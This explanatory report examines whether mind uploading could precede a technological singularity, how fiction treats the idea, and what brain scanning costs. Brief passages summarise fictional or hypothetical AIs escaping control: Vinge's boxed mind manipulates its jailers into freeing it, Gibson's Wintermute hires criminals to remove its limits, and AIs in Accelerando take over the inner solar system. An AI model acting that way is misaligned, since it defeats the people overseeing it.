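# Mind uploading before a technological singularity, and the migration of civilisation into virtual space

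## The three claims and the terms they use

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a human mind into a computer. Engineers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to build a software model of it, and the running model would keep the person's memories and character. No one has done this, even for a mouse. The technological singularity is a proposed period in which minds better or faster than ours drive technical change too fast for present humans to foresee or follow. Most people who write about it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it. In a less common scenario, people upload their minds before there is any superintelligence, meaning an intelligence far above the best humans in nearly every field. Civilisation then moves into virtual space, and planets become computers to make room for it.

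The first of the three claims is that mind uploading will come before a technological singularity. The second is that civilisation will then migrate into virtual space, meaning that most of its people and activity will move into computed environments. The third concerns the use of matter and energy. Planetary conversion means rebuilding a planet's matter into computers and the energy collectors that power them. On a larger scale, a Dyson swarm is a cloud of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. Physical limits on such machines include the Landauer limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, which rises in proportion to temperature.

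Each claim can be true without the others. A laboratory could upload a few hundred people decades before superintelligence while everybody else kept their bodies and the planets stayed as they are. People could also migrate long after superintelligent AI arrived, perhaps because the AI worked out how to upload them. Or an AI could take a planet apart for its own computing without anyone having been uploaded. One development could still motivate another, since a civilisation of copyable minds would have an obvious use for more computers. But if each claim has even odds given that the earlier ones are true, the whole scenario has a one in eight chance.

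The first claim also allows artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive before uploads, as long as superintelligence does not. AGI is a machine that can do roughly all the mental work humans can, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. "Uploads-first" means that uploads arrive before any other kind of human-level AI, and "AI-first" means the reverse. The first claim is true in an uploads-first history, provided that uploads come before superintelligence too. It is also true in a mixed history, where AGI comes first and helps neuroscientists finish the work on uploading before superintelligence arrives. The likelihood of a mixed history depends mostly on how long the gap between AGI and superintelligence lasts.

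### Emulations, simulations and uploads

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal causal processes as well as its outward behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "simulation" for a model that matches the brain's outputs but does not necessarily reproduce the processes behind them. Its example is a large language model, an AI system that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on a person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would find the actual memory trace or report that there is none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

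The distinction between simulation and emulation comes from *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap for the field by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), which also states it in symbols. A system with internal state $x$ and input $I$ changes by a rule $f$, so that $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and gives the output $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A model of it has its own state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$. The model simulates the system if, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if $F$ and $f$ are also the same rule, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

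A model of a human brain probably couldn't pass either test if the tests are applied strictly. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny initial differences grow until the outputs diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model would do something the original brain might well have done, though not exactly what it does.

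The definition excludes some things that people have called uploading. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed an alternative for readers who disliked surgery: a wearable computer that would watch its owner for years, learn to anticipate every response and take over when the owner died. It would also have data on the owner's genetic makeup and perhaps their brainwaves, which is more information than a diary provides. But it is a simulation by the definition above, because it still learns about the person from the outside.

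How much of a brain does a model have to include? In a web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same team list their minimum:

- approximately all of the neurons
- an accurate connectome, the complete map of a brain's neurons and the connections between them
- a diversity of cell types
- neurons modelled at least as "point neurons", single electrical units with no internal geometry
- a timescale fine enough to follow the neurons' firing

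Even "whole brain" has no settled meaning. Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at 90 per cent of neurons in their full report, but at 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of the volume in the web summary. A model that meets the minimum counts as an emulation, though it may not be an accurate one. Plasticity, the lasting changes in neurons and their connections by which a brain learns, is not on the short list. An emulation without it could not form new long-term memories, so it would be poorly suited to life in any society, virtual or physical.

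A model could meet all of these criteria without reproducing any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom rank the possible levels of success. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. At the next level, an "individual" emulation keeps most of one brain's memories and skills, and its activity resembles that brain's more than any other's. If the brain is an animal's, someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. In this report, an upload is a running emulation of one particular person's brain, with that person's memories and character. The second claim depends on this definition, because a generic human model might be a very useful worker, but running it would not move anyone into virtual space.

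Whether the upload is the person is a question still higher on the ladder, and Sandberg and Bostrom leave it to philosophers. Moravec thinks it is, because he considers a person to be a pattern and a process, and the matter that carries the pattern to be irrelevant.

Partial brain models may be useful in themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom expected them to contribute to pattern recognition and AI. AI that borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain is called neuromorphic AI, and it counts as AI when the question is whether uploading or AI comes first.

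### FLOP/s, doubling time and speed-up

Floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) are the usual measure of computing speed. One operation is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as 3.7 × 2.1. The web summary by Zanichelli and colleagues gives about $10^{19}$ FLOP/s for a model on the scale of a human brain. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one operation every second, they would need about forty years to do what such a model does in one second.

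Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) tells a parable about a man who owns a lake. Lily pads cover less than 1 per cent of it, so he feels safe going on holiday, and he comes back to find the whole lake covered and his fish dead. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, enough to cover the lake, and take three weeks if the doubling time is three days.

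Speed-up is how many years of experience an upload has in one calendar year. At a speed-up of 1,000, one calendar month holds about 83 years of experience, which Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, rounded up to a century. Running the same model a thousand times faster takes a thousand times the FLOP/s, or $10^{22}$ on the figure above. Early uploads could have a speed-up below 1, which means they would live more slowly than their originals did.

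### What "singularity" means

The oldest of the main ideas is that machines could design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and humans would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

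He also thought that building the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. Sandberg and Bostrom, by contrast, hypothesise that emulation requires only an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change state, and that one could run the emulation without learning why it is intelligent. They admit that some functional understanding is necessary in practice, if only to tell which data matter. If the hypothesis holds, an upload could exist before anybody has a theory of intelligence, which is one reason to take the uploads-first order seriously.

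In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his essays, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge dates his first use of the term "singularity" in print to a piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the idea at greater length. It uses the term for the change that follows when technology creates entities with greater than human intelligence, a point past which our existing models of the world must be discarded. Vinge knew that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had recalled John von Neumann talking earlier about accelerating progress and an approaching "singularity" in human history. But he thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, while Vinge himself considered the superhuman minds essential.

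Vinge saw several routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks and their users might do so together. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly. Vinge did not list uploading, although he cited Moravec's work on computer hardware in the same essay.

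Vinge does discuss minds that are merely fast, when he considers whether anyone could keep a superintelligence locked up. He imagines a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, and argues that within a few years of his own time the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge calls this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. He doubts that speed can substitute for it, because a dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years without arriving at a human insight.

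Kurzweil bases his version of the singularity on trends. He defines it as a future period in which technical change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He says the growth will stay finite, though it will look nearly vertical to an unenhanced human. As part of this change, he expects people to merge with their technology, leaving no distinction between human and machine or between physical and virtual reality. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) defines the singularity more specifically as an event he expects around 2045, when layers of virtual neurons in the cloud will extend our brains and we will merge with AI.

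Some people care most about the idea that prediction fails beyond the singularity. Hal Finney explains this worry with an analogy in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a mailing-list debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). If posthumans are to humans as humans are to insects, trying to work out what posthumans will do is hopeless.

### Whether fast uploads already count

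Suppose a thousand engineers upload themselves and run at 1,000 times the speed of a biological brain. Together they do a million person-years of work each calendar year. Has the singularity happened?

By Kurzweil's definition, a civilisation that has migrated into computers has quite possibly already gone through the singularity. Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to bring some 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, an average of 200 years of progress per calendar year. The uploaded engineers might exceed that rate in fields limited mainly by thinking, but they would not in fields that have to wait for cell cultures to grow or for a rocket to reach Jupiter. The merger of physical and virtual reality matters more here than the pace of progress. If most of a civilisation lives in computers and no longer separates the two, Kurzweil's transition has largely taken place,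 so "migration before the singularity" is nearly a contradiction.

Good's definition gives a different answer. Each engineer is only as clever as before, so none of them is an ultraintelligent machine, though they are well placed to build one. Vinge's account could support either answer. He counts fast thinking as a form of superintelligence, but he also says that the best guesses about the world after the singularity come from thinking about the strong kind. Uploads fit Finney's analogy poorly because they are human minds, and other humans can reason about what they want, even if events move too fast to follow.

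So whether uploads come "before the singularity" depends partly on how "singularity" is defined. A single upload running at ordinary speed is not a singularity under any definition, so the most modest form of the first claim is compatible with all of them. But a whole civilisation of fast uploads rebuilding planets is a singularity under some definitions and not others.

From here on, the singularity means the arrival of superintelligence. An unmodified human mind does not count as a superintelligence, even if it runs a thousand times faster and is copied a billion times, but an upload altered until it outthinks the best humans in nearly every field does. One drawback of this definition is that a well-organised population of fast uploads could transform the world as thoroughly as a superintelligence would, yet would not qualify as a singularity. But the definition leaves open whether uploading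 or the singularity comes first, which a definition that included uploads would not. It also allows for the uploads themselves becoming the superintelligence. Moravec expected the newly uploaded to start altering themselves almost at once, first to hold off boredom and then to enlarge their memory, so the interval between uploading and the singularity might be short.

### Where the scenario came from

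Most of the scenario is already in Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which he adapted the next year into *After Life*. In his best-known scene, a robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that models that layer, and checks the program's signals against the real ones. The patient can press a button, as often as they like, to switch the model in for the tissue. Once they notice no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and goes down to the next, until the skull is empty and the mind is in the computer. The patient can then speed up, make copies and travel between planets as a laser message. Moravec ends with the third claim, describing a civilisation that spreads outward from the sun "converting nonlife into mind".

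However, Moravec's text, which did the most to popularise migration and the conversion of matter, assumes the AI-first order, in which advanced AI arrives before uploading. He expected the AI industry to be selling superb intellectual capabilities by about 2030, and he offered uploading as a way for people to avoid spending a long life listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. The surgeon in his account of uploading is a robot with a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he calls it an annoying certainty that superintelligent machines will overtake us in every area.

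Transhumanists, who wanted technology to carry humans past their biological limits, developed the uploads-first version in their writing in the early 1990s. The economist Robin Hanson worked through this scenario in a 1994 essay. *Pattern Identity* quotes a passage from it in which billions of uploads live in a single high-rise, some of them under an artificial sun that rises 260 times a day, which implies that they run about 260 times faster than biological humans.

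## Which comes first in fiction

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), published in the same year as Hanson's essay, describes a 2045 in which rich people survive their deaths as software and nobody has built a superintelligence. Several later works start from a similar premise. Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) opens in 2975, when most people are software and some have never had a body. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family from a world much like ours into a solar system whose planets are being dismantled. In Neal Stephenson's *Fall; or, Dodge in Hell* (2019), a video-game billionaire dies and wakes up alone in a digital afterlife. The animated series *Pantheon* (2022–2023) begins with a teenager who gets messages from her dead father, whose brain a technology company has scanned and is running as software.

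The writer qntm (Sam Hughes) has written about the subject at two very different scales. His short story "Lena" (2021) is a mock encyclopedia article about a single brain scan. A vast machine built into the sun underlies the plot of his novel *Ra*, which he began serialising in 2011. By contrast, William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) has powerful AIs but no full uploads.

| Work | What arrives first | Why people migrate | Where the computing comes from | Does superintelligence follow? |
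|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Permutation City* | Uploads, running slowly | To escape death | Rented machines, then a universe that needs no machines | No |
| *Diaspora* | Uploads | Mostly by choice | Dedicated machines, some deep underground | No runaway, though people can redesign their minds |
| *Accelerando* | Uploaded lobsters, with AIs beside them | Cheap space travel and room to think | Chips, then dismantled planets | Yes, and it drives the humans out |
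| *Fall* | Uploads of the dead | For an afterlife | Data centres that absorb more and more of the economy | No |
| *Pantheon* | Uploads | Companies take the first ones; later people choose it | Data centres, and in the finale a structure around a star | Yes |
| *Ra* | The story starts long after both | It is already history | A machine in the sun | It is not the main subject |
| "Lena" | One upload, in 2031 | Nobody does | Ordinary commercial computers | No |
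| *Neuromancer* | AI | Nobody does | Company mainframes | Yes, when two AIs merge |

Most of these stories include only some of the scenario's three claims. "Lena" has uploads without migration. In *Diaspora*, most of humanity moved into software in the twenty-first century, but about nine hundred years later Earth still has forests and people living on it. *Pantheon* comes closest to the whole sequence, but its characters create new artificial minds not long after the first uploads.

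### Slow Copies and scarce computing

Egan calls his uploads Copies. *Permutation City* opens in June 2045, when the fifth Copy of Paul Durham wakes in a virtual flat in Sydney. He tries to shut himself down but finds that the original Durham has disabled the exit. The previous four Copies had all shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of subjective time after waking.

His brain model runs seventeen times slower than a living brain (a speed-up of about 0.06), so he experiences about three weeks per calendar year. A realistic visit to a Copy requires relatives to slow their own minds by the same factor. An afternoon's visit then takes half a week, so most relatives send videos instead.

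Egan's Copy runs on a cubic metre of optical crystal containing more than a billion processors, one of a few hundred in a vault somewhere on Earth. He doesn't know which city he is in, because the work goes to whichever contractor bids lowest. Running an upload means simulating both a mind and a world, and Egan's engineers save computing on the world, so most of it goes to the Copy himself. The software models his neurons in the greatest detail, including each one's receptors for caffeine, and the rest of his body more finely than anything around it. It renders the room only as sharply as he can see it, so a painting behind his back is reduced to a single grey rectangle. The people in the street are recordings, as hard as steel to the touch, and the pavement turns into a treadmill when he tries to leave the block.

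A rich Copy lives on a private machine and pays for it from a trust fund. Poorer ones buy time on a global computing market, where they bid against customers such as a project to steer typhoons. Some can afford to run only when prices are low, and then tens or hundreds of times slower than a human, which makes them too slow for most jobs, so they cannot earn enough to run faster. Even at the standard rate, a Copy needs 170 calendar years of hosting to experience ten more years. Slightly more than four doublings in chip speed would bring a Copy level with the living, and four more would make the Copy about seventeen times faster than they are. The fifth Durham expects this to happen eventually and considers having himself suspended until then.

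In Egan's novel, 98 per cent of Copies are of the very old or the terminally ill, most of whom have already spent millions on conventional medicine. Fifteen per cent of these Copies still choose to end their existence after waking, usually within hours. Every Copy of a young, healthy person has also chosen to end its existence, knowing that the original is still alive outside. Egan's 2045 therefore satisfies the first claim but not the second. The technology works, but civilisation does not move into virtual space because uploading is slow and expensive and the original gets nothing from it.

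Durham's solution is to create a virtual world whose inhabitants never have to pay for computing. He hires a programmer to design the seed of a complete virtual biosphere. Egan says in his synopsis that the biosphere would need far more power than all the computers on Earth have. Durham thinks he can do without them because of what the novel calls the Dust Theory, which holds that a mind is only a pattern of states, and that any scattered collection of events contains that pattern if read in the right order. He therefore expects the virtual world, once started, to continue in the "dust" after the computers stop.

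In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Egan says he doesn't take the idea very seriously, although he has yet to hear a purely logical refutation. His objection is empirical. We observe orderly physical laws, but if every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those with orderly laws by billions to one. The one large virtual civilisation in *Permutation City* therefore depends for its computing on a theory that Egan thinks the evidence counts against.

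### Lobsters and the measure of a gram

*Accelerando* also begins with uploads, but of lobsters rather than humans. In its first chapter, researchers in San Diego are uploading them one neuron at a time, starting with the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that helps control digestion. *Lobsters* (2007), a post on a blog about biology in science fiction, explains that Stross took this from real research. Biologists had mapped the ganglion thoroughly and built computer models of it. Stross invented the upload of a whole lobster, which goes far beyond a model of one ganglion.

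By the end of the 2010s in the novel, the uploaded lobsters are helping to mine an asteroid with elderly expert systems (AI programs that follow rules taken from human specialists). On Earth, forward-looking politicians want to give the growing population of AIs a vote. Stross says in the same chapter that human uploading is not yet practical. His hero Manfred gets around this by spreading his thinking across software agents in his glasses. When a thief steals the glasses, Manfred can't remember who he is, and the thief, who has put them on, starts closing Manfred's deals. The glasses resemble Moravec's wearable computer, which was meant to learn its owner's responses. The order of events in the novel is therefore mixed, with animal uploads first, then AIs and heavily augmented people, then human uploads.

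Stross tracks all this with one number, the computing power of the solar system divided by the mass of its planets. He measures it in MIPS per gram, where one MIPS is a million instructions, or basic processor steps, per second. He puts the mass of the planets at $2 \times 10^{30}$ grams. In the 2010s of the novel, factories add $10^{23}$ MIPS of chips a day, the same amount as the brains of the babies born that day. About a decade later the solar system will pass 1 MIPS per gram, followed by "singularity", which he describes as the point where extrapolation stops meaning anything.

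At a constant $10^{23}$ MIPS a day, reaching $2 \times 10^{30}$ would take about 55,000 years. But in a later chapter the number of processors doubles every twenty million seconds, or 7.6 months. If production grows at that rate from the start, sixteen doublings, or about ten years, are enough.

Other figures hold up less well. Stross has 45,000 babies born a day, but the real number is more than 300,000. He gives nine billion people a combined $10^{28}$ MIPS, or about $10^{24}$ instructions per second for each brain. Zanichelli and colleagues put a human-scale model at $10^{19}$ FLOP/s. Instructions and floating-point operations aren't quite the same, but that can't account for a factor of 100,000. Stross also gives no reason in the novel why the singularity should come at 1 MIPS per gram rather than 0.1 or 50, and the narrator calls the solar system "still pretty dumb" when it crosses that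 threshold.

As a storytelling device the measure is very good, though. The mass on the bottom of the fraction never changes, so the number can rise only if people build better computers or turn more matter into computers. In the 2040s of the novel it sticks at about 1,000, because nearly all the matter is locked away under the crusts of planets. From there the plot needs somebody to take the planets apart. Manfred was urging this decades earlier, in a speech that Warren Ellis, in *Making the Moon Compute*, quotes: "If it isn't thinking, it isn't working." He wanted to begin with the Moon and Mars. In the event Mercury goes first, rebuilt as solar-powered computers that tolerate heat, and Venus is next in line. Jupiter and the other giants will take many times longer. (Whether physics allows any of this is a separate matter.)

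The planners want to dismantle Jupiter to create a larger simulated space for people to live in, which matches the third claim almost word for word. They estimate that converting everything except the sun would make room for as many minds as a civilisation with ten billion people around every star in the galaxy, or about $10^{21}$ if there are a hundred billion stars. By then, eight out of ten living humans have joined the transformation, and the rest live in gated communities and hill forts.

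In *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, an online essay that collects the novel's decade-by-decade bulletins, the first human uploads described at any length are travellers. Their ship is a slab of computers about the size of a drinks can, and it carries some tens of uploaded people, running at ordinary human speed, to a destination nearly three light years away. Sending even one body would take more energy than the whole Jupiter colony has. An upload weighs almost nothing and can make the trip, which gives a healthy person a better reason to upload than any in Egan's 2045.

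In the last part of the book, which Stross called "Singularity", intelligences that grew out of automated companies and financial software take over the inner solar system. The remaining humans, uploaded or not, move outward to get away from them.

### Uploads as workers and as tools

In "Lena", Miguel Acevedo is the first person to have his brain scanned, but he does not migrate into virtual space. The story follows the image of his brain from 2031 until it becomes obsolete, which Vincent Mercator's *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (2023) places sometime after the twenty-second century. Customers copy the image and put the copies to work in an industry the story calls "workloading", as *Vat Brains Dream of Deletion* (2023) also recounts. Mercator takes the author's theme to be dehumanisation and automation. *Pantheon* opens similarly, with companies that secretly run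 scanned employees and don't tell them they have died.

These stories complicate the second claim. A civilisation could run billions of uploads without having migrated, if most of them were copies of a few useful people who never chose to migrate. qntm's story shows that a large number of uploads does not mean that many people have uploaded. Who would join a population of uploads, and on what terms, is partly an economic question.

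Gibson's *Neuromancer* reverses the order. When it opens, companies already own powerful AIs, and a special police force exists to stop the AIs from becoming more intelligent. One AI, Wintermute, hires a crew of criminals to free it from its built-in limits so that it can merge with another. The nearest thing to an upload in the book is the Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's skills, obsessions and reflexes, which the crew steal because they need his expertise. In return for its help, the recording asks only to be erased afterwards. On its own it can't form new memories, so after each restart it doesn't remember the people it met in earlier sessions. It therefore lacks plasticity and is probably a simulation rather than an emulation.

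In Gibson's world, the recorded human is part of an AI's plan. According to the synopsis at BingeBooks, Ken MacLeod's *Corporation Wars* trilogy has both, with AIs in rebellion and a squad of dead mercenaries brought back to fight. Neither premise is harder to follow than Egan's. Someone who has mostly read Egan might think it natural for uploads to come first, but a reader of Gibson could easily think the opposite.

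### Why uploads suit novelists

The singularity was a professional problem for Vinge as a novelist. In *Technological Singularity*, he reports that writers who honestly tried to extrapolate technology felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now they kept running into it in the near future. He told the magazine Reason that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He had first met the problem in the 1960s, when he proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence to the editor John W. Campbell, who replied that Vinge couldn't write it and neither could anyone else.

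In a later version of the essay, Vinge adds that science-fiction writers have a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible, or for keeping them away from the plot. He uses one in his own novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where the laws of nature prevent superintelligence in our part of the galaxy but permit it farther out.

Putting uploads first can serve the same purpose. It lets a writer change nearly everything about human life, including death and the number of copies of the hero, while keeping a narrator whose thoughts the reader can follow. In *Permutation City*, the reader follows Durham's thoughts before learning that he is a Copy. A reviewer for the magazine Reactor says that this opening "palms the card of strong AI", meaning that it slips in the assumption that software can be conscious. Nobody has to argue for that assumption, because the reader has already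 shared a Copy's worries for a page.

Stross does something similar with a pub. Popular Science's *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* opens with his starship crew, uploads on a mission to meet aliens, sitting in a copy of a 300-year-old Amsterdam bar with a sixteen-page beer menu. One has ordered a cocktail made of baby jellyfish, and a journalist asks whether they believe in the singularity. Stross presumably included these details because readers can make sense of them.

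Uploads are also easier to write about when they are slow and poor. Any novelist knows how to portray the troubles of a mind that runs seventeen times slower than its relatives and owes rent. A mind that ran a million times faster on free hardware would resolve the plot before the other characters had time to act. An author who puts AI first has to depict it from outside, as Gibson does when he has Wintermute speak through the faces of people the hero already knows.

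Damien Broderick (2012) wonders whether "humanist fiction or futurism" can model the future at all if technology brings a wholly unprecedented state of being. If he is right to worry, novels will depict the futures that people can still narrate, and these will lean towards uploads whatever is going to happen. According to the essay on *Accelerando*, Stross avoided one common bias because he wasn't trying to bring about a political outcome, but he introduced another by trying to tell a story that humans could follow.

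### What the stories are evidence of

A novel that follows its premises carefully can test whether they are consistent. SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg* ranks Egan, with Ted Chiang, as perhaps the most rigorous of science fiction's speculative writers, and his readers have checked his work accordingly. In one experiment in *Permutation City*, Durham's computer jumps ten seconds ahead in a Copy's life and works out the intervening states afterwards. Egan concedes that this is almost certainly impossible, because the later state can't be reached without computing thousands of earlier ones. He kept it because he thought the accurate version, which was more complicated, would lose too many readers.

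Durham wants proof that his past in the virtual world is the only one he could have had. The world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together by a fixed rule, and he plans to start it in a "Garden of Eden" state, one that no earlier state could have produced. If he could trace his history back to that state, he thinks, it would have to be the true one. Fifteen years after the book came out, the mathematician Yair Glasner pointed out to Egan that a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill undermines this argument. A cellular automaton has Garden of Eden states only if some of its states could have arisen in more than one way. In symbols, if there is a state $G$ with no $F$ such that $R(F) = G$, where $R$ is the rule, then there are also two different states $H_1$ and $H_2$ with $R(H_1) = R(H_2)$. So under any rule that allows Durham's starting state, he can't always tell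 what came before a given state.

Egan most regrets that his characters let intelligent life evolve inside a simulation and see nothing wrong with it, even though the process would mean billions of creatures suffering and dying. He realised this some years after publication, and he now thinks anyone who did it would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt".

None of this bears on how likely the scenario is. By the standard rule for updating on evidence, the new odds on a claim are the old odds multiplied by

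$$\frac{P(\text{story} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{story} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Egan could have written *Permutation City* just as easily in a world where uploading will never work, so the likelihood ratio is about one and the novel doesn't change the odds. Asked why characters who believe the Dust Theory would bother to act at all, he answers that some people wouldn't, and that he chose the more interesting story. That is a good reason for a novelist, but it doesn't help a forecaster. Stross's lobsters are a partial exception because he drew on laboratory work, but that work is the evidence, and anyone can consult it directly. His dates have also been inaccurate, since no lobsters were mining asteroids when the 2020s began.

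Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but its exact sequence of events less probable. Coherence doesn't settle the order of events either. In Egan's 2045, a Copy runs at a seventeenth of human speed in a rented vault. In Stross's 2040s, uploads run at full speed as they travel between the stars, and engineers have started work on the asteroids and the moons of Jupiter. A careful reader can find mistakes in both books, but none that rules out one future in favour of the other.

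## How a brain would be scanned and run, and how far the work has got

The procedure neuroscientists have in mind starts with a dead brain, whereas Moravec's robot surgeon copied a brain layer by layer while the patient stayed awake and could still back out. Neuroscientists would preserve the brain with chemicals, image it finely enough to see every connection, trace the wiring, work out how each neuron behaves, and run the resulting model in a robotic or virtual body. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on this goal.

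Many of the cost estimates below come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an informal 2026 memo on the discussion site LessWrong. Its author posts as djbinder and lists a physics doctorate and a biosecurity job at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy on their forum profile. The memo relies mainly on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and djbinder used the AI model Claude extensively for the calculations and the writing.

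The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. djbinder counts 170 trillion synapses, or about 2,000 per neuron. Describing one synapse (which neurons it joins, how strong it is, what type it is) takes perhaps 100 bits. The whole wiring diagram would therefore fit into about 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes), which is easy to store but hard to extract from the tissue.

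### Preserving and imaging the tissue

Chemicals first fix the brain tissue in place, so technicians can take months or years to slice and image it. Recordings from live animals cannot take that long. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore think whole-brain recordings may face a fundamental limit, but they consider wiring maps of mammals only difficult.

The drawback is that mistakes are permanent, because the process destroys the brain. The fixing or later processing may distort the tissue, or the team may learn afterwards that a protein they didn't stain for was important. djbinder therefore expects researchers to put at least one complete mouse brain through the process first, and plausibly many.

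Scanning a living person would avoid this, but nobody knows how to do it. Distinguishing individual synapses takes a resolution of about 15 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The best functional MRI scans have a resolution of about 100 micrometres, nearly 7,000 times too coarse. Microscopes can image living tissue at a resolution of about one micrometre, but only to a depth of about a millimetre.

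The established method for dead tissue is electron microscopy. A machine cuts the brain into sections about 30 nanometres thick, and a microscope scans each section with beams of electrons. The fastest instruments record 100 to 200 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per second. If each voxel is 10 nanometres across, a cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ of them, and a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would occupy one microscope for about 80 years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger:

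$$80 \times 2{,}400 \approx 190{,}000 \text{ instrument-years}$$

djbinder puts the cost at around $100 billion. Even then, electron microscopy would leave something out, because it shows shapes and very little chemistry. Receptors, the proteins with which a neuron detects chemical signals, come in many kinds that look identical in these images but affect the synapse differently.

Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can show details that were previously too small to see. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells to 16 to 24 times its original width. They can also add glowing antibodies that stick to particular proteins, revealing four to six kinds of protein in one imaging pass and up to twenty in successive rounds, although each extra round adds time and cost.

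Expansion microscopy is slow at present. LICONN, the most advanced version that labels tissue densely enough to trace the wiring, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. The ExA-SPIM light-sheet microscope records voxels 56 times faster, but not at the necessary resolution. djbinder's lowest estimate assumes somebody will combine the two.

| Method | Instrument-years for one human brain | Rough cost |
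|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | $100 billion |
| Expansion microscopy with today's optics | 900,000 | No estimate |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | $4 billion |

The $4 billion figure is based on an instrument that doesn't exist yet. Finishing in a year would take 16,000 of them and one or two thousand people to process tissue. The figure is still more believable than it looks, because the two halves of the instrument each work separately and neither is exotic. X-ray imaging might eventually make slicing unnecessary, but so far it has resolved synapse-sized detail only in specimens tens of micrometres across.

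### Tracing the wiring

The next step is to extract the connectome, or wiring diagram, from the images. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a million times the size of the connectome. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from one image to the next. It sometimes loses a thin branch or joins two neurons that merely touch, so people have to check its work.

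In the largest human sample with this level of detail, a cubic millimetre of cortex or about a millionth of a brain, researchers have identified about 16,000 neurons and fully proofread 104 of them. According to djbinder, experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron, and at that rate the whole brain would take 300 billion hours, roughly a working week for every person on Earth.

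The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen a long way. The first connectome, from 1986, was of *C. elegans*, a worm a millimetre long with 300 neurons. The team tried to use a computer with 64 kilobytes of memory, found it inadequate, and traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. The project took 15 years and cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent work on larval zebrafish at about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

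Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms and several adult fruit flies. They have also imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. They were still correcting the tracing when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in September 2025. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre, or 0.2 per cent of the brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses.

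The worm maps also show that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between individuals, even those of the same age and sex. Worms with different wiring still behave like worms, so a generic emulation might tolerate a lot of borrowed or averaged data, but an upload probably couldn't, because it has to preserve the differences between people.

### Why the estimate for a mouse fell

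In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain for a complete connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Maximilian Schons, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, recalls in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he found the idea of brain emulation absurd given such numbers. He now thinks a mouse connectome could cost about $100 million and take about five years.

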